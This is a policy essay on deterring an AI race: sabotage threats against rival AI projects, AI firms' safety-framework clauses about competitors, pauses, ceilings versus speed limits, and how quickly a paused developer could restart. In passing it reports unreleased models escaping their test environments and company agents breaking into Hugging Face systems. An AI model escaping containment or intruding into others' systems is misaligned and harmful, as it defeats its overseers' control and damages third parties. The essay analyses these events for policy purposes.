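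A country with few chips would still find it hard to make rivals wonder whether it secretly had a frontier system. Countries with many chips that trail the frontier might not want to create that doubt. AI Frontiers' commentary on observability predicts that states will spread false information understating their progress so that rivals don't sabotage it. Saddam Hussein's experience suggests this would be wise. A rival that suspects a breakthrough may attack because it can't tell whether there has been one, and each side may strike early because it expects the other to.

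None of these threats looks strong against the country at the frontier. If that country holds back from attacking China or Russia, it will mainly be because of their nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think both countries could probably protect those weapons against an AI-enabled first strike. AI capacity short of the frontier is more likely to deter a neighbour that is also behind, or to win concessions from an ally.

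### What followers are building

Governments behind the frontier have been spending heavily on AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", shared data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. South Korea chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver and LG, to compete to build a national model. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus. The sponsors mostly talk about competitiveness, dependence on foreign suppliers, and systems that work well in their own languages.

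These governments are already building the best AI systems they can afford, so they are not hedging in the nuclear sense, which would mean putting something off. Their position is closer to latency as Levite and Dalton use the word, a by-product of civil industry. In foreign policy writing, "hedging" often means avoiding a choice between two great powers, and a country that buys American chips to run Chinese open-weight models is hedging in that sense.

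A government that wanted the option to race might keep the legal power to take over private data centres in an emergency, store spare chips, and assign a team to practise large training runs. Pooling capacity, as the Europeans are doing, gives small countries access to far more chips than they could buy alone, but it would complicate a threat to race because several governments would have to agree to divert a shared data centre in a crisis.

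### A threat against the leader's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They expect that the first state to control superintelligence could dominate the rest, and that rivals who foresaw this would sabotage its project rather than wait. If every state knows that its own bid would meet the same response, none will make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

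The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the last resort as physical strikes on data centres and the power plants that supply them. To limit escalation, rivals under the proposal would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, watch each other's progress, and build data centres far from cities.

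A hedging state threatens to build a weapon if it is attacked, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival goes ahead with it. The MAIM threat is deterrence by denial, and it puts the follower in the position of Israel facing Iran's enrichment plants. The follower needs good spies and saboteurs, and could in principle make the threat with no AI industry at all. In practice, its own models would help it hack the leader's systems and understand what it found there.

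The two kinds of deterrence also differ in whether facilities should be protected. Drell and Jeanloz wanted tunnels to protect weapons plants, but MAIM works only while data centres remain vulnerable to attack. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a commenter writing as a co-author of the MAIM proposal says states should deliberately preserve that mutual vulnerability.

Unlike a promise to build, sabotage can narrow a widening gap. If the follower in the example is 12 months behind and halts the leader for 6 months, the gap shrinks to 6 months without the follower speeding up. But the leader may regard the sabotage as an act of war.

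### The case against MAIM

Some veterans of the nuclear debate have taken up the subject. Mazarr, who proposed virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, co-wrote a RAND analysis that Wildeford and Delaney draw on for several of their points. Ford co-wrote *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (2025) with Craig Wiener.

Wildeford and Delaney mainly object that AI has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A leader can improve its models gradually, without any single step that clearly calls for a rival to act. The commenter answers that rivals could set the threshold at thousands of AI systems doing AI research by themselves, a process that would probably take months and that rivals could detect. METR's findings make that threshold look less clear than it did in 2025. AI already seems to account for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, though people still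 direct the work. A rival that waits for full automation may therefore act too late, while one that treats partial automation as the threshold could justify an attack now.

Even a clear line doesn't help if rivals can't see when someone crosses it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that states probably couldn't see enough. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but a new algorithm may matter more, as DeepSeek's did, and spies close enough to judge a rival's progress are also close enough to steal its work. A government might therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large commercial cloud project for one and attack it.

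Sabotage may only delay an AI project. The owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and copies of the weights will survive in other places, much as Iran's uranium survived under Isfahan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents from nuclear history: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These are not very encouraging, since North Korea built the bomb anyway and Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent. A delay may be enough when the gap is small, but a leader that expects sabotage will harden its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects came to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the threat would rest on missiles alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

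The target could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if American leaders believe that, the threat will not deter them.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that immense stakes and great uncertainty make the calculation volatile. The inequality for preventive attacks, *K* < (*a* − *s*)*H*, shows why. Let *a* now be the chance that the leader achieves dominance without sabotage, and *s* the chance with it. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 10,000 units of harm (*H*) and carrying out an attack would do it 1,000 (*K*). Attacking is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of dominance by more than 10 percentage points. No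 intelligence agency could reliably tell a 9-point cut from an 11-point one, yet that difference would decide whether the state bombs another country's data centres.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the prospect of superintelligence gives states a reason to sabotage one another with or without a doctrine, so they should agree on some rules. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 supports the claim about sabotage, but Israel and the United States were much stronger than Iran and did not have to fear a nuclear reply. Under MAIM, the country that is behind would have to attack the country that is ahead, and for China that means attacking the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. The follower's threat is most believable for the least escalatory attacks, such as stealing weights or quietly spoiling a training run, both of which it could deny.

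## Firms that hold back, and AI limits that leave the means to resume

Private companies build almost all of the leading AI models. Sabotaging a rival's data centre would be a crime, so the threats open to them are commercial. A company can threaten to train a stronger model or to release one it already has.

A company that sells no frontier model may lack the chips, money or researchers to keep up. It may be staying a few months behind on purpose, because copying what works is cheaper than discovering it. Or it may have trained stronger models than it sells.

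A company that can't keep up, like a state in that position, can't deter its rivals by threatening to speed up, because they expect it to go as fast as it can whatever they do. A company that chooses to follow can promise to match any new model within months, which reduces what the leader can earn from that model. A company with a finished model in reserve comes closest to having a latent deterrent, because it could respond in days, about as fast as a state could assemble one of Mazarr's virtual arsenals.

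In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). In November, Anthropic put off its newest model by six weeks, also citing safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A delay like this deters nobody unless the company also tells its rivals what would make it release the model.

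Economists have described a commercial threat that does work this way. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm may build more factories than it needs, so that a newcomer expects a price war and stays out. But AI companies have little idle capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because demand was straining its computers. AI companies also compete without being provoked. If a company will release its model as soon as that is profitable, a rival loses nothing extra by going first. In the inequality for deterrence, *p* and *q* are then nearly equal, and the comparison between competition and deterrence no longer holds.

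### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards for dangerous models, contain something closer to a conditional threat. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

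Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the risk. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

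OpenAI made nearly the opposite promise in its 2018 charter, where it said it would stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first, and would help it instead. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before continuing.

The competitor clauses are weak threats. A company reckless enough to release a dangerous model without safeguards is unlikely to hold back for fear that OpenAI will weaken its own, because the added danger would fall on everyone and the company has already shown little concern for danger. The clauses also offer little assurance. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors offers the most, because a rival that raises its standards can expect Anthropic to do the same. OpenAI's clause only allows it to lower its safeguards. If every developer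 adopted that clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless company.

The clauses mainly serve as a warning to rivals that restraint may not last. The warning is honest, and because a company would have to announce a change, other companies and governments would at least know when restraint had ended. But the warning also gives rivals one more reason to expect a race.

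In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each cut back training in response to accidents with their own models, without waiting for the other to do the same. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and again in September after another escape. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and stopped non-essential training after escapes in tests of its own models, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A rival's threat had no visible part in either company's decision.

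### Whether a careful company has to lead

Anthropic once seemed to stay behind its competitors by choice. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though this was never a hard public commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic presented its Claude 3 models as better than their competitors, and by 2026 it was leading the field.

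Amodei defends that position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a successful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which others copy its safety practices, and hiring is his example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He believes the effect is stronger for the company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

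The events of that autumn give his argument some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. By the end of the month, six AI companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his. The accord was voluntary, though, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

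Other companies had their own reasons to worry, and fear may have influenced them as much as Anthropic's example did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to his staff about a joint pause before Amodei's September essay appeared.

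The case for staying behind starts from Amodei's admission. If each advance by a leader makes its rivals hurry, a careful company does some harm by leading and must do enough good to make up for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a company in Anthropic's position should judge whether it does. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

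A follower could also do a good deal of safety research. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and they would remain one if Anthropic were six months behind. But the newest models may fail in new ways, and a researcher six months behind could miss more when progress speeds up.

Being ahead matters most in bargaining. If a company that is behind proposes a pause, rivals will suspect that it wants time to catch up, whereas a leader that offers to stop is giving something up. This is a good reason for a company to be ahead when it makes such an offer, but a poor reason to stay ahead year after year without getting an agreement.

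### A ceiling or a speed limit

OpenAI made an offer of this sort on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

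A limit on AI development that lets companies keep their chips, staff and methods is close to a virtual arsenal. Everyone stops at a line, but any of the companies could start again.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* positions is

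*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

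Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's losses, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A company stopped by a cap on pretraining could go on improving its models through reinforcement learning, much as a state under a treaty that counted only plutonium could go on working on warheads. Kaplan thinks that improving models this way may be more dangerous.

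The companies' scores cannot be compared either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A common test would solve this, but developers could then train their models to do well on it.

Amodei prefers to control the pace. His five principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. If developer A is six months ahead of developer B, a ceiling lets B catch up six months after A reaches it, while a speed limit that binds both equally keeps A six months ahead. Amodei says developers can coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead, which is easier to achieve with a speed limit. Followers have more to gain from a ceiling, so the companies could agree that AI is moving too fast and still disagree about which limit to adopt.

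### Who could restart first

Suppose A and B have both stopped at the limit, and training the next model would take 18 million chip-days. A has 300,000 chips and could finish in 60 days, while B has 200,000 and would need 90. If A restarts in secret and B notices and restarts 20 days later, B finishes on day 110, 50 days after A.

B might well take longer than 20 days to notice, because AI companies would keep using their data centres to serve customers throughout the pause. A could move some of its chips to training without any change visible in satellite images.

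The value of a 50-day lead depends on the new model. If it is only a better product, A gains some customers and may lose them when B catches up. If it doubles the speed of A's research, A makes 100 days of ordinary progress before B has the same help. B then speeds up too and stays 50 days behind, but 50 days now represents twice as much progress. As in the rearmament game, two companies that trust each other will wait if the new model is only a better product, but trust may not help if the model would greatly speed up research.

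A ceiling would therefore be most stable well below the level at which AI speeds up its own development. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that the leading firms have already passed that level. If they stopped now, each would keep a model that could help it resume development.

An idle nuclear complex decays, as the United States learned with Fogbank, but AI capacity could grow during a pause. Engineers would stay in practice by serving customers, suppliers would deliver more chips, and researchers would find better methods. If the number of chips and the efficiency of the methods each doubled every year, a run that took A 60 days at the start of the pause would take less than four days two years later. A longer pause would therefore leave less warning of its end.

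A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop this growth. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit far below the computation already used to train leading models. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored data centres. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

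The ban on research is the hardest part to enforce, since a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre, but the design needs it. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If methods became ten times as efficient during the pause, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁵. MIRI's researchers think their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though they concede that the political will does not exist. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay the benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

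### Ways to make a restart slower or less tempting

Several remedies could shorten A's lead or give others more time to respond.

| Remedy | A's lead in the example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each company to 200,000 chips | 20 days | A loses chips that serve its customers |
| Inspectors who notice a restart in 5 days | 35 days | They must see trade secrets |
| A required notice period before any restart | Still 50 days if A cheats | It binds only those who obey |
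| One shared data centre for all frontier training | None while sharing lasts | Whoever controls the site could seize it |

Chip limits and inspection work best together. With equal chips and a five-day warning, A's lead falls to five days, which is hardly worth breaking an agreement for. Inspectors would also have to count chips that companies rent from others.

Much deeper cuts, to 20,000 chips each, would lengthen the run to 900 days. A would still finish 20 days before B, but B and everyone else would have 880 days to respond after discovering the restart. Cuts this deep would end most of the AI services that people now use, and better methods would gradually shorten the 900 days.

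The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could act as inspectors, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They would see far more than a satellite could. But rivals may have to trust an evaluator's verdict without seeing the grounds for it, as with METR's redacted assessment. A government might also worry that an evaluator from a rival country could pass secrets to that country.

A notice period would not stop a company determined to cheat, but it could prevent a race that nobody wanted. A company alarmed by a rumour could wait for its rival's formal notice before restarting. It would have to believe that the rival would give notice, so a notice period also depends on inspection.

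A shared data centre would remove the advantage of having more chips. Spreading several centres across different countries, like the atomic plants in the 1946 plan, would offer some protection against seizure. But each centre would need enough chips to be useful after a seizure, and thieves would have more places to steal the model from. Smaller companies might also object to letting the current leaders decide who could train models.

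Companies within one country have a better remedy, because their government can fine a company that cheats, take its chips or close its data centres. Even a voluntary agreement may need legal backing, because competitors who agree not to improve their products risk breaking antitrust rules. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

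National law applies only within a country's borders. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body would face the same problem as the inspectors in Schell's plan. If China or the United States restarted development, the body could raise the alarm, but the other country's main response would be to restart too.
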